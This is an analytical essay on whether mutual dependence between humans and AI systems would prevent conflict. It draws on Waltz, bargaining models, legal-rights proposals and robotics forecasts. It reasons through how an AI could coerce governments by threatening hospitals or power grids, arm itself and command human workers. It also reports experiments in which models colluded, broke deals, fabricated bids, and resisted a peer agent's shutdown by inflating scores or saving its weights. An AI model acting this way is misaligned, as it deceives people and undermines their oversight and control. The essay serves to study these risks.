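Even if fighting would badly harm both sides, premise 4 does not follow. For Waltz, balancing requires only that no authority stands above the actors and that the actors wish to survive. Both conditions could hold even if an AI system depended on people for almost everything.

Heninger's argument rests on Waltz's second requirement, that units wish to survive. An AI that wants to survive has a reason to spare the people it depends on, but also a reason to guard against them, because they can switch it off. An AI that did not care about surviving would have neither reason. Anyone who relies on an AI's wish to survive to rule out extermination therefore has to accept that the same wish could lead it to balance against humans.

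It is easier to deny that there is anarchy. Companies now own AI systems, and governments have authority over those companies. Anarchy in Waltz's sense would begin only if some AI systems escaped the control of both. If that happened, their dependence on people would not create a new authority over them.

Waltz also says that states try to control what they depend on, or to need it less. An AI system that sought control would try to gain power over the grid or the people who run it. If it sought to depend less on people, it would stockpile chips, make its code more efficient or encourage companies to build robots. People who relied on AI systems might likewise insist on keeping an off switch, or train hospital staff to work without AI. Each of these steps could be purely a precaution, but each would weaken the other side's ability to make threats, so needing another party can be a motive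 for balancing against it.

Dependence doesn't always have this effect. Canada has long sold most of its exports to the far stronger United States without arming against it, although no authority stands above the two countries. Canada accepted this dependence while relations were good, but when the United States raised tariffs on Canadian goods in 2025, the Canadian government began looking harder for other customers. Humans and AI systems might live peacefully in the same way for as long as they trusted each other, but mutual need would not be the source of that trust.

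Strength also affects the terms of exchange. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a war, suppose the two sides agree that each gets what it could expect from fighting, plus half of what a war would have destroyed. Suppose too that one side can arm until its chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%. The table compares how they would divide the resources if a war would destroy 20% of them, as in the original example, with how they would divide them if mutual dependence made war more destructive.

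| Resources a war would destroy | Shares when equally strong | Shares when one side has a 75% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% |
| 60% | 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% |
| 100% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

Arming gains the stronger side another 20% of the resources when a war would destroy 20% of them, but only another 10% when a war would destroy 60%. In this example, dependence does reduce the incentive to arm, so a defender of premise 4 is partly right. But the incentive disappears only if a war would leave nothing for the winner. Otherwise, actors can still build up their strength to bargain for better terms, as the Xiongnu did when they raided China and then offered peace.

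### A division of labour by exchange

Humans and AI systems might divide work between them whether or not they balanced against each other. They could do this by exchange, where each side can refuse an offer, or by command, where one side sets the other's tasks.

Salib and Goldstein propose a legal basis for exchange. Under present law an AI system cannot own anything or make an enforceable contract, and its owner may take whatever it earns or delete it. They model the result as a prisoner's dilemma between people and a misaligned AI system of roughly human ability. If each leaves the other alone, both get 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would have preferred peace.

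A contract not to fight would not help, because if the AI broke it and overthrew humanity, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to have the rights to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can. An AI system could then sell a vaccine for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it failed to deliver.

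In their model, each such deal is worth 3 points to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack ends the relationship, whereas peaceful partners can go on trading. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than a successful attack would have brought, so neither gains by attacking a partner it expects to keep trading.

The result depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. That is too optimistic, because if each deal is worth 1% less to a side than the one before, all its future deals together are worth only 300 points, however long the trade lasts. For the total to pass 5,000, the value has to fall by less than 0.06% from one deal to the next. The point values are only illustrative, and real deals might be worth far more, but an AI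 system that expected its owner to replace it within months would still have little reason to wait for the later profits.

Trust is also a problem, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. A side's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to attack and how much trade is worth. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 points in the long run, a side should choose it only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, the side can accept a risk of up to about 83%. Legal rights could help by showing AI systems that people intend to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein would not grant AI systems rights to privacy, to reproduce or to improve themselves, because these rights could let the systems gain power quickly or make their power hard to judge.

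A realist would object that law has little effect when nobody can enforce it. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, their users and the police do not live in anarchy, and that the law influences all of them. The reply is fair, but it concedes Waltz's main point. The trade is safe because courts have authority over both parties, just as a government has authority over the tailor and the cobbler. Their proposal would make balancing less necessary by extending an existing authority to AI systems, which mutual need alone could not do. They also accept that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts.

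The proposal also works only while people have something to sell. AI systems might buy people's land or computers, but once these were sold, further trade would depend on the value of human labour. Salib and Goldstein, like Noah Smith, think that AI systems short of chips might keep hiring people, but that those short of energy might let people starve. An AI system that needed nothing from people and could easily defeat them would have no reason to keep trading. In Mohseni's model, gains from exchange can run out even earlier, while the AI still needs people to some extent. Mohseni also cites Matthew Barnett for the opposing view that an AI which no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. This view is more plausible if the AI has no use for their land and energy.

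Salib and Goldstein suggest that, to delay this outcome, the law might forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve at work that they value and that people still do better. The last restriction would be meant to preserve a dependence on people that AI systems would have reason to escape.

### A division of labour by command

In the present division of labour, people command AI systems. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom Mohseni cites, expects people to remain in charge however intelligent the systems become, because people set the systems' goals.

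Salib and Goldstein describe a version of this arrangement in which AI systems have a few basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, but must still work mostly for human purposes. An AI system gets 1,500 points if it obeys and 1,000 if it rebels, so it obeys, and its owners get 3,500. The owners are exploiting it, but it has no better option. The arithmetic would be the same if an AI system gave the orders and people obeyed. Salib and Goldstein also show that the arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack in the original game is worth 3,999 points instead of 5,000, no level of protection can make both obedience worthwhile for one side and exploitation worthwhile for the other.

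Cotra and Lee discuss workers with cameras and earpieces, who show what AI command over people could look like in practice. The AI would need these workers for their bodies, not their knowledge. Lee thinks an AI model could make all the high-level decisions for a whole society organised this way if enough people were willing. But he doesn't think people would put up with it, and he hopes they wouldn't.

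Warehouse work gives some reason to doubt him. For years, workers have worn headsets through which software tells them which shelf to go to and what to pick up. They accept this as a job, and they can leave it. Workers' ability to refuse, rather than the headset, shows whether a division of labour works by exchange or by command. Durkheim also recognised a forced division of labour this way.

If people did refuse, an AI system without robots could not make them work without human guards, whom it would have to keep loyal. The cameras would help by showing whether each worker was following instructions. The mamluks lived for centuries off peasants who far outnumbered them, but they did their own fighting. An AI system would depend on its guards as well as its workers. Lee's doubt is therefore much stronger for an AI system that has to coerce tens of millions of people in mines, forests and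 power stations around the world than for one that can pay most of them and threaten the rest.

If AI systems directed human workers, that would also change how much each side needed the other. People who only followed instructions might forget how to run a power station, or never learn. They could still stop it by walking out, but keeping it running without the AI would be harder. They might even help make themselves unnecessary. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny self-replicating machines.

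Biology offers an extreme case of need without influence. Mohseni observes that the best-known lasting relationships between very unequal partners are not balanced partnerships. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, which put the host cell in control of them. Our cells cannot do without mitochondria, but this has not given the mitochondria any independence. People can plan and resist, so their fate need not be similar.

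### What dependence rules out

Dependence on humans gives an AI system that wants to survive a very strong reason not to kill everyone early on, but only if the system understands how dependent it is. An AI that overestimated its ability to run a power grid could make the mistake Heninger describes, and its later failure would not undo the harm.

Even an AI that made no such mistake would have a reason to protect only the people it needed and those who kept them alive. If the tens of millions of workers in Cotra's guess and everyone who supported them came to 400 million people, they would still be only about 5% of humanity.

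Mutual dependence does not prevent an AI system from coercing people or arming itself. If it ran a country's hospitals and power grid, it could threaten to shut them down until the government met its demands. To arm itself, it could earn money and buy weapons, or offer to design weapons for a government in exchange for control of some of them.

Mutual need may even encourage alliances. A government facing a stronger rival might offer an AI system electricity, chips and guards in return for help in a war. The AI would get the physical labour it lacked, and the government would get an ally that could not easily do without it. Other people would then have to balance against a coalition of humans and AI systems held together partly by the AI's need for human help.

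## What shared dependence does to alliances among AI systems

An AI system could also look for allies among other AI systems, and one fear about a world with several misaligned systems is that they would join forces against humanity. The like-units objection may seem to support this fear. AI systems differ from people in function, but they do similar work to one another and all need electricity, chips and human labour. By Waltz's test, two AI systems would be much more alike than either would be like humanity.

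In Waltz's account, alliances depend on relative power rather than likeness. States that are free to choose tend to join the weaker side because the stronger one is the greater danger to them. If people could switch off two AI systems at will, people would be the stronger side, and the systems would have a reason to ally against them. But if one of the systems became far stronger than anyone else, the other might be safer siding with people.

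Depending on the same resources gives AI systems reasons both to compete and to cooperate. If there is too little electricity for two AI systems, each has a reason to seek the favor of the people who supply it, by offering them more or by reporting what the other system is planning. But both would get better terms if they stopped bidding against each other, and both would be safer if people could not cut off either system's power.

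After Arab producers cut oil supplies in 1973, France pursued its own deals with the producers. The United States and most of its allies set up the International Energy Agency in 1974, agreeing to hold emergency stocks and share oil in a shortage. France did not join until 1992. All these countries needed the same oil, so their shared dependence does not explain why they chose differently.

### Two AI systems and one supplier

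Suppose a single human coalition controls the electricity and can work with only one of two identical AI systems. In Mohseni's model, the system that wins the coalition's cooperation is fully productive, while the other keeps only a fraction θ of its productivity. Let each system have one unit of resources and a capability of 1, and let θ be 0.5. As in the earlier examples, a tenth of the resources is enough to keep people working.

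If one system offers people a tenth of its resources, it keeps 0.9. The other would produce only 0.5 without people, so it gains by offering a fifth and keeping 0.8. They keep outbidding each other until the offer reaches one half, which leaves the winner with 0.5, the same as the loser. The human payoff is then about 0.86, compared with 0.33 from a tenth of the resources and 0.63 before AI.

Mohseni shows that this kind of competition can raise the human share to at most 1 − θ. If θ were 0.9, neither system would offer humans more than a tenth, which a single AI system with strong bargaining power would have given them anyway. AI systems that hardly need human help will not offer much for it, even when they compete for it.

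The same reasoning suggests that people gain less when the AI systems are unequally dependent, a case Mohseni does not work out. If one system has a θ of 0.5 and the other 0.8, the more independent one will offer at most a fifth. Its rival would offer up to a half if it had to, but needs only slightly more than a fifth to win. That leaves people with a payoff of about 0.55, less than they had before AI. To get more, they would have to bargain hard with the winner.

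The AI systems could instead agree not to compete. One would offer people 0.1 of what it produced and give the other system 0.2, leaving each system with 0.7 instead of 0.5. But people might refuse, and if they could hold out for 0.5, the AI systems would gain nothing from the agreement.

Either system could also cheat. The one that agreed to stay out could offer people slightly more than 0.1 and keep almost 0.9, and the winner could refuse to pay its partner. Suppose the situation repeats and any cheating leads to open bidding from then on. The agreement then holds only if each system values the next round at least half as much as the present one. People could encourage cheating by offering the excluded system a better deal.

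### Two AI systems and several suppliers

If three separate human groups each control enough electricity for one AI system, and only two AI systems are buying, the groups undercut each other until they get about a tenth of the resources and each AI system keeps about 0.9. This result is an inference, because Mohseni models competing AI systems and competing suppliers separately.

| Situation, with θ at 0.5 | Share offered to the human supplier | What each AI system has |
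|---|---|---|
| One human coalition, AI systems bid against each other | A half | 0.5 |
| One human coalition, AI systems act together and people accept their offer | A tenth | 0.7 |
| Three human groups compete to supply two AI systems | About a tenth | About 0.9 |

The AI systems do better in the last case partly because there is enough electricity for both. Four AI systems seeking electricity from the three groups would have to bid against each other again. A side has leverage when it has too few members to meet the other side's needs.

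When people act together, they gain leverage over competing AI systems but also give those systems a reason to stop competing. An agreement between the two systems is worth up to 0.4 in total against a united coalition and nothing against suppliers who already undercut each other. A united coalition could also shut both systems down at once, which would give them a common reason to resist it. Even when suppliers are divided, the systems may still share an interest in keeping people divided.

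### Whether they can share what they need

The bidding war depends on people being able to work with only one AI system. If the coalition had enough electricity for both systems, neither would need to outbid the other. They would still share a reason to resist the coalition, because it could refuse to supply either of them. Plentiful supplies might therefore make an alliance between the systems more likely.

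AI systems could also share an interest in some inputs while competing for others. If two systems ran on the same grid, both would need its operators to keep working, and a payment that kept them there would benefit both. But each would still want more of the electricity for itself and would prefer the other to pay the operators. Chips are harder to share, because a chip running one system at full capacity cannot run another.

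### Copies and systems with different goals

AI systems could be much more alike than any two states. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can easily duplicate AI software and spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. Mohseni accepts that copies of one model, or AI systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. In the first example, the two bidders would then act as one buyer, removing the competition that raised the human share.

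Copies need not cooperate, though. Two copies that both want a disease cured may not care which one gets the electricity, but if each wants to keep itself running, they want different things even though their software is identical. Hammond and colleagues also distinguish conflict between agents with different goals from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together. Even two copies with the same goal could damage each other's plans if they could not communicate.

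In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether language models behave differently when told they are playing against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a model maximized its own points by contributing nothing, but the pair earned the most if both contributed everything. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The experimenters told each model either that it faced another AI agent or, falsely, that it faced itself.

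The false information changed average contributions by up to about 4 points, in both directions. When GPT-4o was told it was playing itself, it contributed 2.3 points less if both models had been instructed to put collective welfare first, and 3.0 points more if both had been instructed to be selfish. The effects were much smaller after the experimenters reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasons and stopped repeating the opponent's name each round. In a further test with four real copies of a model, Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more when it was told they were copies and instructed to serve the group, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference. These are older models in a toy game, but the results give little support to the idea that AI systems will reliably cooperate just because they recognise that they are alike.

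Differences in goals may weaken cooperation among AI systems more than differences in ability do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models set prices in a simulated market over many rounds. Two sellers based on the same model, both instructed to maximise long-run profit, charged 22% more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10% when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less information about past prices. But when a larger model played a smaller one, prices were still 21% above the competitive level, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

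The number of sellers also mattered, though not in a simple way. Three patient sellers charged 36% above the competitive price, four charged 11% and five only 3%. The comparison with AI systems is only an analogy, because Keppo and colleagues studied sellers and AI systems seeking electricity would be buyers. It suggests that a strong AI system and a weak one might be able to act together against human suppliers, but that a large group, or a pair with very different time horizons, would find it harder.

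### Experiments with deals and loyalty

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has put models in a situation much closer to the example of the broken agreement. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. In a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent a bottle for a chance to take its rivals' customers.

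TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke agreements with its rivals and fabricated supplier bids. AI systems competing for human help might likewise lie to their suppliers about what others were offering. But each model's task in the test was to make more money than the others, so none could win by sharing the profits equally. Two AI systems that both wanted to survive would not necessarily have to outdo each other.

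*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) is more favourable to alliances. In its two games, language models tended to cooperate when the instructions described several rounds and one player's gain did not have to be another's loss. The results also depended on the wording of the instructions and on the model, so they do not show a general disposition to cooperate.

AI systems may also ally against other AI systems. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game in which four AI agents compete to collect apples and can "zap" one another. In one run, two agents repeatedly zapped the other two to hold them back, sometimes passing up apples they could have collected so that they could zap their opponents on the next turn.

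Other experiments test whether models will protect each other from people. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeats work by Potter and colleagues (2026), who had found that models sometimes resist the shutdown of another AI agent. In one scenario, a model scores the work of another agent, which will be shut down if it fails. The experimenters chose work that deserved to fail and measured whether the model inflated the score. In another, a model moves files off a server that is about to close, with instructions to leave older files behind. Those files include the other agent's weights, the numbers it needs to run, and the experimenters counted how often the model saved the weights anyway.

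The replication used five models and ran each combination of model, scenario and relationship 50 times. It confirmed that models generally did more to protect agents with which they had a good working record, but did not confirm the size of the effect. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. In one model family, larger models tended to protect their peers less, though not at every step up in size.

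In the most useful comparison, the experimenters replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how far the models protected the human and the AI agent. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, and the effect of a good working record suggests that a model might be as willing to side with a helpful human supplier as with another model. However, the models were not competing with the agents they protected for anything they needed, so the experiments can't show whether models would still protect other agents during a shortage of electricity.

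METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is weak evidence about alliances between independent systems, because agents working within one company's infrastructure do not have to secure separate supplies of electricity and chips from people who could play them off against each other.

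## Whether robots would make AI systems like units

AI systems have a reason to bid for human help, or to agree not to bid for it, only while they need that help. If robots took over the mining, building and repair that people do now, AI systems could do every kind of work that people do, and the difference in function behind the like-units objection would disappear. Ajeya Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to live without people within ten years. Timothy Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Even if Cotra is right, humans and AI systems would be alike in this respect only if people could still live without AI.

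### Ability and deployment

Cotra counts an AI population as self-sufficient only if it could keep copying itself after every human died, and knowing how to do all this work would not be enough for that. Suppose an AI system could run a power station with robots, but the owners still employed people. If those people died, the system would have to build and install robots quickly to keep the grid running. Cotra thinks it might struggle, though it might find a creative way round the problem.

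Waltz also classifies states by the tasks they perform, so by his test an AI system that could run the whole chip industry but left the work to people would still have a different function from theirs. Its unused ability would matter in a dispute, because if the chipmakers went on strike, the system could start setting up its own factories while its existing chips lasted.

Cotra expects AI companies to put such abilities to use quickly. She doubts that regulation, custom or physical obstacles would hold them back for more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and open to new technology, and because AI companies could try to take over parts of the supply chain that lagged behind. Her argument is more convincing for chip design than for power lines and copper mines, which other companies own and governments regulate more heavily. Cotra also expects a confusing period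 in which robots do much of the work and nobody knows how hard it would be to replace the few remaining human workers.

Her test also demands that the AI population sustain itself indefinitely. It would have to find new ores and energy sources as the old ones ran out, cope with heat and pollution from its own factories, and protect itself against rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. An AI population that ran for a century after the last human died and then gradually stopped working would fail the test, though too late to help humanity.

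### How much of itself a factory can make

In 1980, a NASA study group designed a 100-ton factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the group's account, is still a good guide to what living without people would involve for AI systems. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells.

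The central problem was closure, meaning the share of the parts, energy and information a production system needs that it makes or obtains for itself. Full closure has three components:

- matter closure, the ability to make every part and material;
- energy closure, the ability to supply enough power in the right form;
- information closure, the ability to control every step of the work.

A factory with full closure still takes in sunlight and soil, but it does not need anyone else to provide them.

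According to the group, matter closure is possible only if each kind of part adds, on average, fewer than one new kind to the list of parts the factory must make. The list grows because every part requires a machine to make it, and that machine has parts of its own. If a factory starts with 1,000 kinds and each adds half a new one on average, the 1,000 add 500, those add 250, and so on until the list ends at 2,000. If each kind adds 0.9 of a new one, the list ends at 10,000. If each adds one or more, the list never ends, and the factory can never make all its own parts.

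The group thought the list would end because most machines use similar shafts, motors and wires, and one machine can make many different parts. It pointed out that the world's industry already makes all the machines it uses. But that industry includes people, and the group did not know how small a machine economy could be and still supply itself.

The last few per cent of closure require the most raw material. The group calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain the chemical elements in each kilogram of product. Between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil would supply 90% of the material. A factory that used only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms to supply all of it, and one that used the 84 elements of American industry would need nearly 3,000. The group concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and import the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts", such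 as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

An AI population without people would need chips to run on but would have nowhere to import them from. Chips are light and hard to make, so they are among the first things a Moon factory would import from Earth. Growth would not remove the need for imports. In the group's simplest case, one factory becomes 512 after ten working years, and together they make 51,200 tons of machinery a year. If 4% of that weight still came from Earth, yearly imports would have risen from 4 tons to about 2,000.

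But the factory designed around 18 elements reached full closure far more cheaply than the one that copied American industry. AI systems could likewise choose simpler machines that they could build themselves, as long as slow or bulky machines were good enough.

### Why the last jobs can keep many people

Engineers came close to removing people from some factories decades ago. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the same NASA study, describe an American production system in which three operators and a supervisor did the work of about 30 operators. The Japanese company FANUC was about to open a plant where robots would build other robots. It expected to need 100 supervisory staff in the first year and 200 in the fifth, less than a tenth of the usual number for the same output. A Japanese government study from the 1970s described a hypothetical factory with a crew of 10 in place of about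 750 workers, and listed self-reproduction among its goals.

FANUC has since become famous for production lines that run for weeks with hardly anyone present, yet it still employs thousands of people. Chip factories are similar. Vehicles on overhead tracks carry silicon wafers from machine to machine, and people rarely touch the wafers, but TSMC had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024. Many of them develop new processes, maintain the machines, and work out why batches of chips fail.

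If robots took over 99% of the work of supplying AI systems, more than 1% of the workers might still be needed. Suppose 10 million people do this work, and robots take over 99% of what each person does. If people could do the remaining work anywhere and at any time, 100,000 of them would be enough. But if the work is spread over 300,000 sites that each need someone on duty day and night, it would take about 1.3 million people, because covering the 168 hours in a week takes slightly more than four people working 40 hours each. Travelling repair crews and remote control could reduce this number, but a crew can only help with problems that can wait for it to arrive.

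In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that every major industry would still stop completely without people. Combine harvesters do much of the heavy work on a modern farm, but they would stand idle without operators. The share of work done by machines is therefore a poor guide to Mohseni's θ, the fraction of its productivity that an AI would keep if humans stopped cooperating. If robots did 99% of the work in the AI supply chain but the remaining 1% was indispensable, θ would still fall to zero once stocks ran out.

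This may exaggerate how much AI systems need the last workers. Companies often keep people in awkward jobs because people cost less than robots, so a worker's presence doesn't prove that a robot could never do the job. AI systems without people could also leave many jobs undone. They would have no use for farms or hospitals, and they could keep running even if factories stopped for a week whenever something broke.

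### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She kept to the ten-year forecast when she debated Lee in June. Lee gave less than a 10% chance that such a population would exist within twenty years, and a 10 to 20% chance that it never would.

Lee and Cotra agree about more than one would guess from these numbers. Lee had already said he would not be surprised if AI systems had the necessary intelligence within ten years, but he doubts they would have enough bodies, or good enough ones, to use it. Cotra thinks poor control software is probably a bigger obstacle for today's robots than poor bodies, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots much more useful.

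Lee's best example of a physical obstacle is the human hand, which can make very precise movements and is full of touch sensors. Dancing is easier for a robot than picking up something fragile, which requires exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors needed to record what a skilled hand feels. If so, AI systems can't learn touch from recordings the way they learned language from text. Collier also gave the usual reply, that robots may not need to copy the hand. Self-driving cars, for example, see less well than people in some ways but make up for it with radar and lasers.

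Lee concedes that bad hands might not matter much if robots were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. He is more worried about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

How much this matters depends on how long repairs take. If a robot works for 100 hours before it breaks, and another robot can mend it in 20, the fleet has 80 hours left for other work per breakdown. If a repair takes more than 100 hours of robot work, the robots can't keep themselves going, however many there are, and people have to do the rest of the repair work, as they do now.

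Lee also bases his forecast on how slowly other robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from everywhere, which Lee suspects is because of maintenance costs and thin profits. Self-driving cars handled 99% of situations correctly long before companies could trust them with the rest. He thinks it would take ten to twenty years to get from a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

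These examples fit Lee's argument better for delivery robots than for chip factories. A lunch is worth little, so a company can't spend much on delivering it, whereas the AI industry might pay a great deal for a robot that helped it produce more chips. But repairing chipmaking machines is also much harder for a robot than carrying sandwiches along a pavement.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about whether AI systems would have tacit knowledge. Lee is not sure they would, while Cotra expects them to learn it. She sees this as part of a broader pattern in which programmers first automated a few mental tasks one by one, such as arithmetic and chess, and then a single type of AI learned to write essays, answer questions and program at around the same time. She expects physical work to follow the same path, from specialised machines to general-purpose robots that can deal with jobs nobody planned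 for. Lee expects companies to keep combining specialised machines with people, because a simpler robot can usually do 90% of a task more cheaply and a person can carry the parts to it.

Lee also points out that aeroplanes are in some ways far more advanced than birds, yet nobody is close to building a machine that flies on as little energy as a bird and lands on a branch. Some human abilities might likewise be out of reach for machines made of steel and plastic. Cotra gives some weight to the possibility that very intelligent AI systems would skip humanoid robots and design small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough clever AI systems would probably find some way, but thinks the technology could take decades to develop. This possibility is hard to quantify, and it accounts for part of the difference between their forecasts, since Cotra thinks systems much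 more intelligent than people might discover radically new technology quickly.

### Robots in 2026

Manufacturers are making many more humanoid robots than a year ago. Chan (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, cites a count of just over 13,000 shipped in all of 2025. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 in the first half of 2026 alone, up from 5,100 in the same months of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000 for the same half-year. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, describe a Chinese industry report that claims more than 40,000 for China alone. Analysts may disagree about which machines count as humanoid, but the trackers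 that compare the two years show that shipments have risen several times over.

Most of these robots do little that would help keep AI systems running. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went into entertainment, research or the production of training data. Another 19% or so greeted or served customers. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots worldwide. IDC (2026), another market research firm, had put more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. TechNode gives a figure of more than 70% for "industrial and commercial" uses, but "commercial" could include robots that theme parks hire to entertain visitors.

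Little had changed by autumn. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's next set of figures, puts third-quarter shipments at more than 16,000 humanoids. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth. Factories and warehouses were still testing whether using humanoids would work, and Counterpoint expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

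In Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), the manufacturer AgiBot says its robots sort good products from faulty ones on a production line. Setting up the first workstation took about four months, but later copies took only one to two weeks. This supports Cotra's argument, because once one robot has learned a job, adding others to do it is much quicker. It is weaker evidence about Lee's mines and crawl spaces, where no two sites are quite alike.

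Manufacturers also report progress on hands and repair. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that an AgiBot spin-off has made more than 15,000 robot hands and now sells one with touch sensors over its whole surface. 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, says that UBTECH's latest factory robot can work for up to eight hours continuously and takes 30 seconds to change batteries. Its arms detach quickly, which is supposed to cut repair time by 76%. The company does not say how long the robot works before it breaks, which is the figure that matters most to Lee.

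Robots for data centres are at an early stage. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes a Shanghai trade fair where an AgiBot robot inserted optical modules, the small devices that link servers to fibre-optic cables. Another company's robotic arm plugged memory cards and cooling fans into running servers, and a Shanghai factory reportedly uses that company's system to install memory cards. AI systems would need this kind of work to replace worn-out parts, but the demonstrations do not show how often the robots fail or whether they could repair each other.

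Independent experts are more cautious than the manufacturers. Chan quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who calls most humanoids performative rather than functional and says they are fragile and need orderly surroundings. Some Chinese state companies have ordered humanoids for power plants and data centres, but Chan does not report that the robots can run a plant or a data centre. A cleaning service in Beijing sends a human cleaner along with its robot, which folds clothes and changes rubbish bags.

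Lee said in June that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. By that standard, the 2026 figures are some evidence against him. They would be much stronger evidence if the robots had been bought for useful work, because demand for dancing robots could disappear long before any of them repaired a power line.

### How quickly their numbers could grow

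Counterpoint Research expects manufacturers to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If output then doubled every year, it would reach about 51 million in 2036, for a total of about 102 million since the start of 2026. So if robots could already do everything people can, Cotra's ten years would be just enough to reach the lower of Lee's two figures.

Market forecasters expect slower growth. Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AgiBot took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026) cites a projection of nearly 2.6 million humanoids a year by 2035. Starting from 50,000 in 2026, that means growth of about 55% a year and a total of about 7 million robots by the end of 2035, without subtracting any that had worn out. That would be far too few for Lee. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, not all of them humanoid, so 7 million might be enough for her.

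Raw materials would probably not prevent faster growth. UBTECH's factory robot weighs about 60 kilograms, so 51 million of them would weigh roughly 3 million tonnes. Carmakers produce more than 100 million tonnes of vehicles a year. Motors, sensors and hands could be scarcer, and companies will not build tens of millions of robots unless customers have work for them.

Robots could also help build more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, estimate that a fully automated system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology, provided AI did all the thinking. The NASA group also used one year for its Moon factory, but as a working assumption. Both figures apply only after robots can do every job in the process. Until then, growth depends on how fast companies can hire people,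 build factories and find customers, so we cannot infer from a one-year doubling time when self-sufficiency would begin.

### Who could live without whom

Robots would change only what AI systems need from people. People's need for AI depends on how much essential work they have handed over to it in the meantime. The table combines these two needs, applying Cotra's idea to both sides. She and Lee do not discuss Waltz, so the comparison with like units is an inference.

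| | AI cannot live without humans | AI can live without humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans can live without AI** | AI depends on humans, as it does today | Each can live without the other, so they are like units in the self-sufficient sense |
| **Humans cannot live without AI** | Each depends on the other | Humans depend on AI |

Robots would let AI systems do all the work they need, including the physical work they now depend on humans for. If people keep the ability to run farms, power stations and hospitals themselves, robots can make humans and AI systems alike. If people have lost that ability, humans would become the specialised and dependent side, as AI systems are now.

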